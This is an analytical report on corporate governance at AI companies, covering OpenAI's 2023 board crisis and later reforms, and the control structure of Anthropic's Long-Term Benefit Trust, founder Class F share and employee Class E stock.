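Toner said the directors acted on a "pattern of behavior" and not on any single event. She cited Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight, according to *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026). She also mentioned complaints from two of his executives. McCauley gave similar reasons, saying in a deposition, "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us" (quoted in The Mendocino Voice, 2026).

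The two executives were Sutskever and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. At the independent directors' request, Sutskever collected his evidence in a 52-page memo, which accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. He also wrote a memo about Brockman. He sent both memos only to the independent directors, as disappearing emails, because he thought if Altman found out about the discussions, Altman would "find a way to make them disappear".

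Most or all of the screenshots in the memo came from Murati, and Sutskever did little to check them. He repeated what Murati had heard about why Altman had left an earlier job, but did not ask the person who had told her. In the memo, he suggested several people the board might talk to, but he knew of no discussion among the directors about doing so. He told OpenAI's lawyer that he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

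Murati later supported part of the memo under oath. One of its complaints was about whether GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI released in November 2023, needed review by an internal safety board. Murati testified that Altman had wrongly told her the legal team had cleared a model to skip that review. She answered "no" when asked whether he was telling the truth, according to Futurism's *Under Oath*. Altman denies that he deceived anyone and told the jury he felt bad about "the misunderstandings".

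Witnesses also differ on how long the plan had existed. Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reports that Sutskever said he spent about a year collecting evidence for the board. In his deposition, he said "planning" was the wrong word because for most of that time he saw no way to succeed.

### November 17 to 22, 2023

On Friday, November 17, the board announced that Altman was leaving as chief executive and as a director. The vote was 4–0, according to the news site Piedmont Exedra. *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* dates it to November 16, so the directors may have voted the evening before they told him. In the announcement, OpenAI (2023) said the reason was that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", but gave no example. Murati became interim chief executive. The board removed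 Brockman as its chair but expected him to stay on as an executive. He resigned that day, and SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023) reported that three senior researchers had also left.

Microsoft chief executive Satya Nadella, whose company was OpenAI's largest investor, testified that he had no warning of Altman's dismissal and could not get clear answers from the directors afterwards. He called the episode "amateur city", according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*. Within 24 hours, Microsoft had done the legal work for a new subsidiary that could hire Altman, Brockman and much of the staff, The American Bazaar reports.

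That weekend the directors looked for a way to keep OpenAI operating. Sutskever testified that on Saturday or Sunday they held a call with the leaders of Anthropic, including Dario and Daniela Amodei, about a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. He didn't know which side had proposed it. He opposed the idea, and remembered that the other directors were much more supportive, Toner most of all. The talks ended quickly after Anthropic raised practical obstacles.

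OpenAI's executives told the directors that the company would be destroyed unless Altman returned, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with the mission. Sutskever recalled Toner answering that it would be consistent. He disagreed with her at the time, though he could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right.

On Sunday, November 19, talks about Altman's return broke down. The board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch, who became OpenAI's third chief executive in three days. Late that night Nadella announced that Altman and Brockman would join Microsoft to lead a new research team.

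On Monday, OpenAI's staff published a letter threatening to follow Altman and Brockman unless the directors resigned and reinstated both men. The first version had about 500 signatures, and the final one had over 750, roughly 97% of the company's approximately 770 employees. Sutskever also signed, and said publicly that he regretted his part in the dismissal. That evening, *After being blindsided by Sam Altman firing* (Jones, 2023) reported that Nadella wanted changes to OpenAI's governance.

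The staff also had money at stake. Press reports at the time described a planned sale in which the investment firm Thrive Capital would buy employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. The sale would not go ahead if the company collapsed.

Late on November 21, Pacific time, OpenAI announced that Altman would return. The new board had three members: Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, as chair; Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary; and D'Angelo. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. At the end of November, OpenAI confirmed that Microsoft would have a non-voting observer on the board. Altman didn't regain his seat until March 2024.

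Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, presented these terms as Altman's. *Altman Testifies in OpenAI Trial, Fires Back at Accusations of Cofounder Musk* (Luciano-Adams, 2026) describes Molo pressing Altman about conditions that included the old board's departure and a new board approved by Nadella. OpenAI's lawyer had Altman clarify that the outgoing directors had dismissed him, rehired him and appointed their successors. Both accounts can be accurate, because the old directors cast every vote but had very little choice by the time they rehired him.

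### WilmerHale's review

In December 2023 the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. The firm conducted dozens of interviews and reviewed more than 30,000 documents, according to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024. OpenAI has not published the full report. Taylor and Summers, who had both joined the board under the agreement that brought Altman back, oversaw the review. Sutskever said he had no reason to doubt their independence, but they had an interest in a finding that let the company move on.

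WilmerHale attributed the dismissal to a loss of trust between Altman and the old board. It found that the directors had acted within their "broad discretion", but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". The second finding is weaker than it sounds, because a board may dismiss a chief executive it no longer trusts without proving that it has to. Taylor told reporters that the old board had acted in good faith, according to OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024).

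The review found that the directors acted quickly, without a full inquiry and without letting Altman respond. Sutskever agreed under oath that the process was rushed, which he put down to the board's inexperience. Yet the directors' announcement described a "deliberative review process", and WilmerHale concluded that the announcement was accurate about their decision and reasons. A process without a full inquiry seems hard to call deliberative, unless the directors deliberated mainly among themselves.

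WilmerHale also found that the dismissal did not arise from concerns about product safety or security, but the trial evidence complicates this finding. Sutskever's memo included the dispute over the safety review of GPT-4 Turbo, and he testified that Altman's conduct was not conducive to creating safe AGI. McCauley said she doubted the nonprofit's oversight of the company when the stakes for AI safety were about to rise. The directors doubted that Altman would tell them if a product was dangerous, although they do not seem to have thought that any particular product was. That doubt was also a safety concern, because the board's job was to supervise a risky technology.

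Murati's position is the hardest to determine. She supplied much of the evidence, and Sutskever says he and she had discussed removing Altman "for a long time". But she testified that she wanted Altman to stay as chief executive and had pressed the directors for a fuller justification, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Documents from the trial reportedly show her privately backing the board's decision while talking to Altman about his return. The directors may have taken her complaints as support for a dismissal she had never firmly endorsed.

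### Why the dismissal did not last

The board's legal power to dismiss Altman worked. He lost his job and his seat, and no shareholder could vote the directors out. The vote also gave D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner a majority without Sutskever, because only four directors remained once Altman and Brockman were gone. They could still have outvoted Sutskever when he changed sides on Monday.

The directors could not keep the company's people and money in place. OpenAI's employees could resign, and California law makes most agreements not to work for a competitor unenforceable. Microsoft, which already supplied OpenAI's computing and had a license to its technology, was offering to hire them, so a researcher could leave and carry on with much the same work there. Each expected departure also gave the remaining staff more reason to go, since few people would want to stay at a 770-person laboratory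 after most of their colleagues had left. If nearly everyone had left, the directors would still have controlled OpenAI's name and code, but the company would have had debts to its suppliers and little to offer new investors.

Unlike the directors of an ordinary company, a charity's directors don't owe investors a profit, so in such a conflict they can let the business fail if the mission requires it. Toner's remark to the executives pointed to this option, but letting OpenAI fail would probably not have helped the mission, because the same people would have built the same models at Microsoft, with no charity in charge. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, told the jury that she signed the staff letter to avoid this outcome, because she expected Microsoft to care less about safety.

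The strongest of several competing explanations is that the directors prepared badly. They hadn't warned Microsoft, secured a committed successor, or written down reasons they were willing to share. Sutskever had not expected the staff to feel strongly either way, which was a serious misjudgment. If the directors had named a respected successor and given a few concrete examples of Altman's dishonesty, they might have kept the support of some of the staff, and perhaps 400 employees would have signed the letter instead of 750.

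But preparation would have required telling more people, and the directors kept quiet because they feared that Altman would stop them if he found out. There is also some evidence that better reasons would not have been enough. In 2026 two former directors and two former executives described his alleged dishonesty under oath, in far more detail than the board gave in 2023, and he kept his job. The comparison is imperfect because by then the board and many of the employees were different.

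Employees' shares must have mattered to some of those who signed, but no evidence shows how much money mattered compared with loyalty, fear or peer pressure. Sutskever owned a stake that he valued at about $7 billion in May 2026, and he testified that he had not worried about losing it that weekend. He said he changed sides to save the company, and called his vote to reinstate Altman "a Hail Mary". Campbell signed for a reason unrelated to her shares. A financial motive also fits the main explanation, because a board finds it harder to defy employees who own valuable shares.

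Microsoft's offer made the staff's threat to leave believable. Nadella said he wanted to "hang on to the band" and to keep Altman and Brockman from starting a new company or joining Google or xAI. Those alternatives suggest the staff would have had somewhere to go without Microsoft, though the move would have been slower and much less certain. Microsoft had no vote on the OpenAI board, so its influence came from what it could offer the people the board needed.

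The case for dismissal was also weaker than it should have been, because no one had checked much of the memo. This helps to explain why the directors told Murati and Nadella so little when they asked for reasons. It does not explain the outcome by itself, because hardly any of the employees who signed the letter had seen the evidence.

The staff may also have been bluffing. Altman wrote afterwards that OpenAI had not lost a single employee, and even the three researchers who resigned on Friday came back. The directors gave in before anyone could find out how many of the 750 would have left. They had good reason not to wait, since they would have learned the number only by losing the staff.

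The Novo Nordisk Foundation had a much easier task when it overrode its company's board in 2025. No competitor was offering to hire the company's whole workforce, and the company would have kept its factories and patents even if employees had left.

### Repairs since 2023

In March 2024, the board reinstated Altman as a director and elected three new members: Sue Desmond-Hellmann, who had led the Gates Foundation; Nicole Seligman, a former top lawyer at Sony; and Fidji Simo, who ran the delivery company Instacart. OpenAI also adopted new governance guidelines and a stronger conflict-of-interest policy, opened an anonymous whistleblower hotline, and created more board committees, including one on mission and strategy.

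These changes address weaknesses of the old board. Employees can now complain to the company without going through Altman, so a future board might not depend on one executive's screenshots. The new directors also had far more experience of large organizations than those they replaced, but Campbell objected that they lacked "the same kind of safety experience". Kolter and Christiano have since brought that expertise to the Foundation's board, though neither votes on the Group board.

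Of the four directors who voted to dismiss Altman, only D'Angelo still has a seat. He sits on the Safety and Security Committee, according to Inside Philanthropy. Vélez and Vince, the newest members of both boards, add financial experience before a possible listing (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*).

If nobody has left since September 2026, about 82% of the Foundation's directors also sit on the Group board, down from 88% in May. The Group board now has nine members, as many as the nonprofit's board had at the start of 2023. If dismissing Altman requires a majority of all directors, it would take five votes. If three directors left, as happened in 2023, it would take four.

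None of the published reforms would stop employees from leaving. A hotline can give directors better evidence, and a committee can help them judge it, but neither makes the company less dependent on one person. OpenAI has not published a succession plan. A stock-market listing could make a dismissal easier, because employees could sell shares on any trading day instead of waiting for a sale that might collapse. It could also make a dismissal harder, because employees would see the share price fall within minutes of an announcement. In a 2024 podcast that Molo played in court, Altman said that the board had the legal ability to dismiss him but that "in practice it didn't quite work", which he called a governance failure.

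The Safety and Security Committee's power to delay a model may be easier to use than the board's power to dismiss a chief executive. Staff would keep their shares and their chief executive, so they would have much less reason to resign over a six-week delay than over Altman's removal. A long halt to a very profitable model would be harder to impose. Christiano (2026) thinks the committee may face hard decisions soon. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, he wrote that he sees a meaningful risk of an irreversible loss of control over AI "in the very near term", and that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce it to an acceptable level.

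## A trust that elects the majority of the board: Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic chose Paul Christiano as one of the first five trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust three years before he joined the OpenAI Foundation's board. The Trust and the Foundation each elect directors of a company and exist to keep that company to its mission. Unlike the Foundation, the Trust gains nothing when the company's value rises. Its one share of Anthropic pays no money, and its trustees have no financial stake in the company.

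Anthropic created the Trust because it thought its status as a public benefit corporation (PBC) was not enough. That status allows directors to consider the public, but only stockholders can elect, remove or sue them. Anthropic argued in 2023 that these rights push directors to put stockholders first. Customers can refuse a bad contract, but people harmed by a misused AI model had no chance to bargain for safeguards. Anthropic wanted "a different kind of stockholder" that could replace directors who neglected the public.

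### What the trustees can and can't do

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a "purpose trust" under Delaware law, which means its trustees hold property to achieve an aim. In an ordinary private trust, trustees hold property for particular people, who can sue if the trustees misuse it. The Long-Term Benefit Trust has the same aim as Anthropic. Its trustees must use their powers to ensure that the company responsibly balances stockholders' financial interests, its public benefit and the interests of the people it affects. This duty doesn't rank safety above the other interests, so a trustee who cared only about safety would arguably breach it.

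A purpose trust has no beneficiaries to sue the trustees, so its founding agreement has to give someone else that right. At Anthropic, the company can sue, as can groups of stockholders who have held a large enough stake for long enough, but the public cannot. Stockholders could not win just because they disliked a director the trustees had chosen, since a court would only make the trustees follow the agreement. But they might argue that the trustees had ignored investors' interests, which the agreement requires them to consider.

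The Trust holds the single share of Class T stock. On the cover of its registration statement, Anthropic says the share "generally" lets the Trust elect and remove the Class T directors, who make up a majority of the board's authorized members. The share carries no vote on other stockholder matters. It has no expiration date, according to *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

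Anthropic's board picked the first trustees after a year-long search. Since then, the trustees have chosen their own colleagues and successors. Nobody outside the Trust can vote a trustee out, which protects trustees who are troublesome to investors but also protects passive ones. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports from the final prospectus that the trustees choose by majority vote and must first notify the board's Nominating and Governance Committee. Trustees can serve any number of terms, but each lasts only one year, so a majority can easily drop a colleague who disagrees with them.

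Anthropic must tell the Trust in advance about certain major actions. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, gives two examples from the company's charter: the transfer of a sufficiently capable model to someone else and the transfer of most of the company's shares. The Trust can't veto these actions, but with notice it can try to stop them through the directors it elects.

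Anthropic's registration statement expressly denies the trustees authority over daily management or strategy, according to Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026). If they learn that Anthropic is about to release a model they consider dangerous, they can advise the chief executive to wait. If he refuses, they can take their concerns to the board, where four of the seven directors can stop the release. If the directors won't act, the trustees can remove the ones they elected and choose others, who can then delay the model or dismiss the chief executive.

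Finding and briefing four new directors could take weeks, and the company might release the model in the meantime. The Trust's power is therefore better suited to slower decisions, such as who should be chief executive or how much to spend on protecting models from theft. Anthropic expected the trustees to leave ordinary commercial strategy alone and focus on long-range risks, for example by making sure managers had incentives to test future models carefully instead of rushing to be first.

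### Filling the board seats

The idea for the Trust dates back almost to Anthropic's founding. The company's first investment documents, in 2021, provided for a "Long-Term Benefit Committee" that would elect its first director in 2023. Anthropic turned the committee into the Trust that year, when it closed its third large funding round, and gave that round's investors their own board seat.

Under the 2023 plan, the Trust would elect one of five directors at first, then two, then three. Each step depended on time and on how much money the company had raised, but the Trust would elect a majority within four years. The board has since grown to seven, so a majority is now four. In the table, the opening dates for the second and third seats come from 2024 press reports.

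| Trust seat | Opened | First filled |
|---|---|---|
| First | 2023 | May 2024, by Jay Kreps, co-founder of the data company Confluent |
| Second | July 2024 | May 2025, by Reed Hastings, co-founder of Netflix |
| Third | November 2024 | February 2026, by Chris Liddell, a former finance chief of Microsoft |
| Fourth | February 2026 | April 2026, by Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis |

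Anthropic didn't say that the Trust had appointed Liddell, but loops infers that it did because the other directors' seats are accounted for. Going by these dates, the Trust took about ten months to fill its second seat and fifteen months to fill its third. Anthropic had said it was opening the seats gradually because a young company often works best with few people to consult, but that doesn't explain why the Trust left seats empty after they opened. Good directors without conflicts of interest may be hard to find, but the Trust had less say than it was entitled to during months when Anthropic's valuation and influence were growing quickly.

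Narasimhan's appointment on April 14, 2026, gave the Trust's directors a majority for the first time. That majority lasted just over five weeks, until Kreps stepped down on May 22, presumably because of a conflict of interest. By October 7 the Trust had not replaced him, which left three directors elected by the Trust and three by stockholders: Dario Amodei, the chief executive; his sister Daniela Amodei, the president; and the investor Yasmin Razavi.

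An empty seat matters because, under the charter in force that October, the chief executive normally broke ties on the board. If the three Trust directors had wanted to delay a model and the other three had wanted to release it, Dario Amodei would have decided. He couldn't break a tie where he had a conflict of interest, which would surely include a vote on dismissing him. But if all six directors voted on that motion and split evenly, it would still fail.

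According to Zinner, the Trust also needs someone else's approval to fill one of its four seats. If the founders or the company's managers can withhold that approval, the Trust can fill only three of the seven board seats against their wishes, one short of a majority. The limit would be much smaller if the approval belonged to a neutral party or served only to screen out candidates with conflicts of interest. If Kreps's old seat is the one that needs approval, the trustees may not be to blame for the long vacancy.

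### Who the trustees are

The Trust has five positions, and four were filled when Anthropic filed its final prospectus in November 2026. Lichtenberg lists the four trustees:

- Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative and used to be a managing director of the charity evaluator GiveWell
- Richard Fontaine, who runs the Center for a New American Security, a think tank
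- Ben Bernanke, who chaired the Federal Reserve from 2006 to 2014
- Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who belongs to JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government on national security.

Shah is the only original trustee still serving. The other four were Christiano; Jason Matheny, who ran the RAND Corporation, a research institute; Kanika Bahl of the charity Evidence Action; and Zach Robinson of Effective Ventures US, another charity. Some later trustees have also left quickly. Anthropic (2026) announced in January that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court, had joined, but he was no longer listed as a trustee in October. Bernanke joined in June and Stubbs in October, so half the trustees had served for less than six months when the company went public.

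The main objection to this group is that it lacks an AI safety specialist. Mowshowitz calls the Trust "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". Nobody with a record like Christiano's has replaced him. The directors the Trust has chosen aren't safety specialists either, since they made their careers in software, films, finance and medicine.

The counterargument is that the trustees' main job is to choose directors, and experience running large institutions under pressure helps with that. Anthropic stressed that Bernanke had steered the central bank through the 2008 financial crisis, and it presented Fontaine's years in government as preparation for the growing overlap between AI and national security. Stubbs knows how to assess a technical claim, even if his field is astronomy. Several of Anthropic's founders are AI researchers, so the board can hear expert opinion.

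But that opinion would come from the people the Trust is supposed to check. If Anthropic's managers told the trustees that a model's safeguards were adequate, the trustees would need help judging whether that was true. Critics have suggested that the Trust hire its own technical staff, who would own no Anthropic stock and whom Anthropic could not dismiss. OpenAI has nearly the opposite problem, because Christiano and Kolter have the expertise but no vote on the company's board.

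### Who can overrule the Trust

The designers of Anthropic's Trust allowed for changes to its terms. In 2023, Morley and colleagues described three ways to make them. The trustees and stockholders could agree to a change. The trustees and directors could also agree to one, but only until the Trust gained the right to elect a majority of the board. A large enough majority of stockholders could make a change without the trustees' consent.

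The third route was a "failsafe" against trustees who used their powers badly. Anthropic reasoned that nobody gets an experimental structure right the first time, and that investors would need protection if this one went wrong. The required majority would rise over time because the company would have more experience with the Trust and more dangerous technology. Earlier versions of the charter reportedly set the majority at 75%, rising to 85%, and included alternative routes. Press reports in 2026 also put it at 85%.

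The rules appear to have changed with the stock-market listing. According to loops, the charter Anthropic adopted in September 2026 gives other stockholders no way to override the Trust. The Trust's share can be converted into an ordinary one only if the Trust and large majorities of several other classes of stock agree. Loops concluded that any override must be in the trust agreement, which was not public at the time.

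Mowshowitz read the registration statement that Anthropic filed three weeks later and concluded that the founders "with the employees" can overrule the Trust. The founders would act through the Class F share, which belongs to a company they own, and the employees through Class E stock, which votes only on a few specified matters. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) fits this reading. It reported in September that employees' shares would serve as tie-breakers on some corporate issues, and a company would obviously want a tie-breaker for a dispute between its founders and the Trust.

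The best-supported account is therefore that, since the listing, the founders and the employees can overrule the Trust if they agree. This account rests on one commentator's reading, and he doesn't specify in his summary what majority of employees is required. The older stockholder route may also still exist.

Suppose, for example, that Anthropic has 5,000 employees with one Class E vote each, and that the rule requires only a bare majority of them. A majority of the seven co-founders decides how to vote the Class F share, so four of them are enough. Those four and 2,501 employees could overrule the Trust, even if every trustee, the other three founders and all the public stockholders objected. If the rule required two thirds of the employees, the four founders would need 3,334.

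In November 2023, about 97% of OpenAI's employees signed the letter demanding Altman's return, which suggests how such a vote might go. In the example, 97% would be 4,850 votes, enough under almost any threshold. OpenAI's staff had to threaten a mass resignation that could have destroyed the company, but Anthropic's staff could simply vote with the founders. A vote would do much less damage. It would also be easier to win, because employees who might hesitate to quit have little to lose by voting.

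The old 85% rule would protect the Trust much better if it applied to the general stockholder vote. The founders' Class F share carries 50.1% of that vote, and the Class A shares, which the public can buy, carry the other 49.9%. To reach 85%, the founders would need another 34.9 points from Class A, or about 70% of its votes. Some of these would come from their own Class A shares, but they would still need to persuade many other stockholders. Outside investors could not reach 85%, or even 75%, without the founders.

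Under either rule, the listing made the Trust safer from outside investors and left the founders as the main threat to it. In 2023, the designers described the failsafe as a protection for stockholders in general. Now a public investor who thinks the trustees are wasting money has no obvious way to use the failsafe, but a chief executive in conflict with the trustees may be able to, if most of his co-founders and the staff support him.

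The Class F share disappears after 90 days with fewer than three of the seven co-founders still at Anthropic. Mowshowitz expects the Trust to run Anthropic after that. The Trust's position would probably be strongest then, since the founders could no longer help employees overrule it.

### What the trustees have done with their power

The Trust's clearest actions are its appointments of directors and new trustees. None of these appointments is known to have gone against management's wishes. Hastings, Liddell and Narasimhan are the sort of experienced executives that a company preparing for a stock-market listing might well have chosen. This doesn't show that the trustees deferred to management, because both could have wanted the same people.

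Trustees also advise Anthropic. The company has consulted them on changes to its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities, and has sent them reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards before releasing the model. They also reportedly advised on one limited model release. In 2023, OpenAI's directors complained that their chief executive told them too little. Regular access to reports helps Anthropic's trustees avoid that problem, since they can at least ask why a safeguard is missing.

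But giving advice is different from using power. The managers may have planned a limited release anyway, or they may have wanted a full one and backed down because the trustees could replace the directors. No public evidence shows which is true, so the Trust's power counts as "never tested".

A serious test of the trust would probably begin with a dispute over money. For example, the trustees might want to hold back a model for six months, while the founders believe the delay would let a competitor overtake Anthropic. The trustees could fill their empty board seat but could not instruct any director, since directors owe their duties to the company and not to whoever elected them. They would have to rely on four directors agreeing with them under pressure. They would also know that replacing those directors could lead the founders to call a vote of the employees, most of whom would hold shares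 that were falling in price.

### Whether the Trust is powerless

*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an article from the website AI Lab Watch, set out the critics' case while Anthropic was still private. Anthropic had publicized the Trust as a reason to believe the company would put safety and shared benefits ahead of profit, but had not published its terms. Stockholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish the Trust with a large enough majority, though the size required was secret. If Amazon, Google and a few other investors held enough shares to reach it, the trustees might never dare to do anything those investors disliked. The article concluded that Anthropic had not shown that the Trust could act against stockholders' wishes.

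This was a fair complaint about the evidence, though the title overstates what the evidence shows. A failsafe that needs 85% of the stock is hard to use, since holders of just over 15% can block it. Even a weak Trust can embarrass Anthropic, which has built much of its reputation on being careful. If investors abolished the Trust during a dispute over safety, customers, regulators and employees would see it as a sign that the company had become less careful.

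In a Harvard paper that Fortune (2026) described in June, Fried and Reiter took the failsafe seriously and still preferred Anthropic's structure to OpenAI's. Fortune called the investors' right to terminate the arrangement a "kill switch". Investors might accept a trust with such a switch more readily than a charity they can never remove, but the switch also makes the Trust less reliable for everyone else. Fried and Reiter don't think Anthropic has resolved that tension. Their paper came before the registration statement, so they could not take account of the founders' and employees' new role.

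Anthropic has defended the Trust modestly, calling it an experiment in 2023 and saying it was "not yet ready to hold this out as an example to emulate". On that view, the gradual transfer of seats and the failsafe were ways to correct mistakes before the stakes became too high. This is a reasonable way to introduce a new legal device, but critics can hold the company to it. By 2026 the Trust had the right to elect a majority of the board and Anthropic was one of the most valuable companies in the world, so the time for easy corrections should be ending. An override that needs only the agreement of founders and employees doesn't obviously fit the promise that changes would get harder.

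The disclosures of 2026 answered some of the critics' objections. They show that the Trust has had the right to elect four of seven directors since February, that its share survives the listing, and that existing trustees choose new ones without needing the board's permission. The company also states, in a document for which it is legally liable, that the trustees don't set strategy. The worry that Amazon and Google could vote the Trust away also looks much weaker, because their shares generally carry no vote.

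The disclosures did less to answer the complaint about late appointments, since Kreps's seat had been empty for four and a half months by early October.

The September charter implies that the Trust is a party to a "Voting Agreement" with other stockholders. This agreement could matter as much as the trust agreement, and it was not public in early October either. Loops points out that it might oblige the Trust to choose directors in a particular way. If so, the trustees could have the right to elect four directors without being free to pick the four they wanted.

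## Founder control through special voting shares

Elon Musk asked for control of a for-profit OpenAI in 2017, before it had a commercial subsidiary. By then, he and the other founders agreed that donations would not pay for their research. According to OpenAI, he wanted most of the equity, initial control of the board and to be chief executive. OpenAI published emails from the period in 2024, while defending itself against his lawsuit. In one from September 2017, Musk wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company", but that this would change quickly as the board grew to twelve or more people.

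On September 20, Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman objected that the plan could end with Musk holding "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". He had told them he didn't want that, but they said the negotiations had shown how much control mattered to him. They thought it made no sense for a company meant to prevent an AI dictatorship to let one man become a dictator if he chose. They also asked Altman why he cared so much about being chief executive. Musk replied the same day that he would stop funding OpenAI until the others committed to keeping it a nonprofit. In early 2018 he favored attaching OpenAI to Tesla, his car company. The others did not agree, and he left the board that February.

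Musk offered to let his control fade, as his defenders can point out, but a promise like that binds a founder only if the company's charter says when the control ends and the founder can't change the charter alone.

### How a small stake can carry most of the votes

Musk planned to control the company by owning most of it. Founders of AI companies can rarely do that for long, because each sale of new shares dilutes their stake. A founder who starts with 60% will own about 10% after eight funding rounds if investors get a fifth of the enlarged company in each round.

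Supervoting stock lets a founder keep control. It pays the same as ordinary stock but carries more votes per share, often ten. If all other shares have one vote each, a founder whose shares carry *k* votes has a majority as long as the founder owns more than 1/(*k* + 1) of the company.

| Votes per founder's share | Smallest stake that gives a majority |
|---|---|
| 1 | Just over 50% |
| 10 | Just over 9.1% |
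| 100 | Just over 1% |

With ten votes a share, the founder in the example still has about 53% of the votes after eight rounds. A ninth round would cut the founder's stake to about 8% and share of the votes to about 47%. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* notes that Mark Zuckerberg at Meta and Evan Spiegel at Snap hold supervoting stock.

Anthropic's founders had no extra votes while the company was private. In August, Weinberg and Pau (2026) reported in *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* that the company wanted to insulate its founders from outside shareholders. According to Lichtenberg, the registration statement gives each co-founder about 240 million shares. He also reports that 846.8 million shares are about 5% of the company, which implies a total of around 17 billion. On those figures,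 each founder owns about 1.4% and all seven together own about 10%.

Ten-vote shares would therefore have given the founders only a narrow majority, which they would soon have lost because each has pledged to give away 80% of their Anthropic equity. That would leave the seven with about 2% of the company and, at ten votes per share, about 17% of the votes. To stay in control, they needed voting power that didn't depend on how much stock they kept.

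### Anthropic's Class F share

The co-founders hold the Class F share through a company called Founder LLC. The share pays nothing, but its 50.1% of the general stockholder vote never shrinks. If Anthropic doubled the number of Class A shares, they would still split the other 49.9%. In September 2026, Business Standard relayed a report that Anthropic was asking its existing shareholders to approve the plan, which resembled one at the software company Palantir. When Palantir listed in 2020, its three founders got special shares that could bring their combined vote to just under half.

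An investor who buys a tenth of Anthropic's Class A shares gets 4.99% of the general vote (10% of 49.9%). At the $1.5 trillion valuation expected before the listing, those shares could cost as much as $100 billion, since about a third of the company's stock is non-voting. If every Class A holder voted against the founders, the founders would still win by 50.1% to 49.9%.

In practice their margin is wider because they also own Class A shares. Their 10% of the company is about a seventh of the Class A stock, which adds about seven percentage points to their share of the general vote. Amodei also votes two charities' shares under irrevocable proxies, according to Rijo (2026) in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*.

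*Anthropic IPO Live* (Wise, 2026) lists the seven members of Founder LLC: Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. Any four of them can direct how the LLC votes the share. Benjamin Mann, who has worked at Anthropic since January 2021 and is often called a co-founder, isn't a member and has no say in the vote.

If most of the founders can't agree, the Class F share generally follows the Class A vote. Suppose Class A holders split 70 to 30 in favor of a proposal. The founders' share then adds 35.07 points for it and 15.03 against, so the overall result is also 70 to 30. The Class A holders, who include the founders, therefore decide the outcome in a deadlock. A deadlock becomes more likely once a founder has left, because six people voting yes or no can tie, while seven can't unless someone abstains.

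### How the founders' control ends

The share has no fixed end date, but it lapses once Founder LLC has had fewer than three members for 90 days. According to Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026), which carries a Reuters report on a draft of the prospectus, a founder can lose membership by quitting, dying, selling too many shares or being removed for cause. Dismissal without cause isn't on that list, so if the list is complete, a chief executive whom the board dismissed because it no longer trusted him could keep his say over the majority vote.

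The limit on selling shares is loose. Lichtenberg calculates that a founder could give away 98% of their stock and stay a member. If all seven did so, they would own about 0.2% of Anthropic and still have 50.1% of the general vote.

Control could also become more concentrated as founders leave, because the number who must agree falls from four of seven members to two of three. If the Amodeis and one other founder were the last three, the brother and sister could direct the share by themselves. Ya Libnan adds that the count includes founders' "successors", a word missing from Lichtenberg's summary of the rule. If departing founders can pass on their membership, the group's control might continue after all of them have left. Mowshowitz expects the founders to run Anthropic largely "indefinitely".

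After the Class F share lapses, Anthropic's board will divide into three groups of similar size, serving staggered three-year terms. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* explains that companies once favored such boards as a defense against hostile takeovers, but that most major US companies now elect every director each year. With staggered terms, a hostile buyer would normally need two annual elections to replace a majority of a seven-member board. But the Trust elects four of Anthropic's seven directors, so the staggered terms would matter most if the Trust had also lost its special share.

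### What the founders' vote reaches

The general vote elects three of Anthropic's seven directors. At the listing, Dario and Daniela Amodei held two of those seats, and the September draft did not name the third director. The founders can't use this vote to choose or remove the Trust's four directors. Popular AI warns against adding the founders' 50.1% to the Trust's board majority as if both were shares of the same vote.

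The founders' vote also decides ordinary shareholder proposals and lets them veto any decision that needs a majority of the general vote. Delaware law normally requires both the board and stockholders to approve a sale of the whole company by merger, so the founders could block a merger that all seven directors and every public investor wanted. They could not force one through, because the board has to agree first. This also applies to most changes to the charter. To drop Anthropic's public benefit status, for example, the founders would need the board to propose the change, but might not need any other stockholder's vote.

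Stockholders don't vote on model releases, so the Class F share doesn't determine them. The founders influence releases mainly through their jobs and board seats. They also have some influence on appointments. Anthropic counts as a "controlled company" under Nasdaq rules, so it doesn't need an independent nominating committee. KSL reports that Anthropic used this exemption to put Daniela Amodei on its nominating committee, which the trustees must notify before they appoint a new trustee.

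### Employees' Class E stock

Anthropic created Class E stock for employees other than the co-founders. Like Class F, it pays nothing. Its most important vote appears to be on whether to overrule the Trust. Employees who also own Class A shares can vote those in the usual way, but the founders can outvote them, as they can other shareholders.

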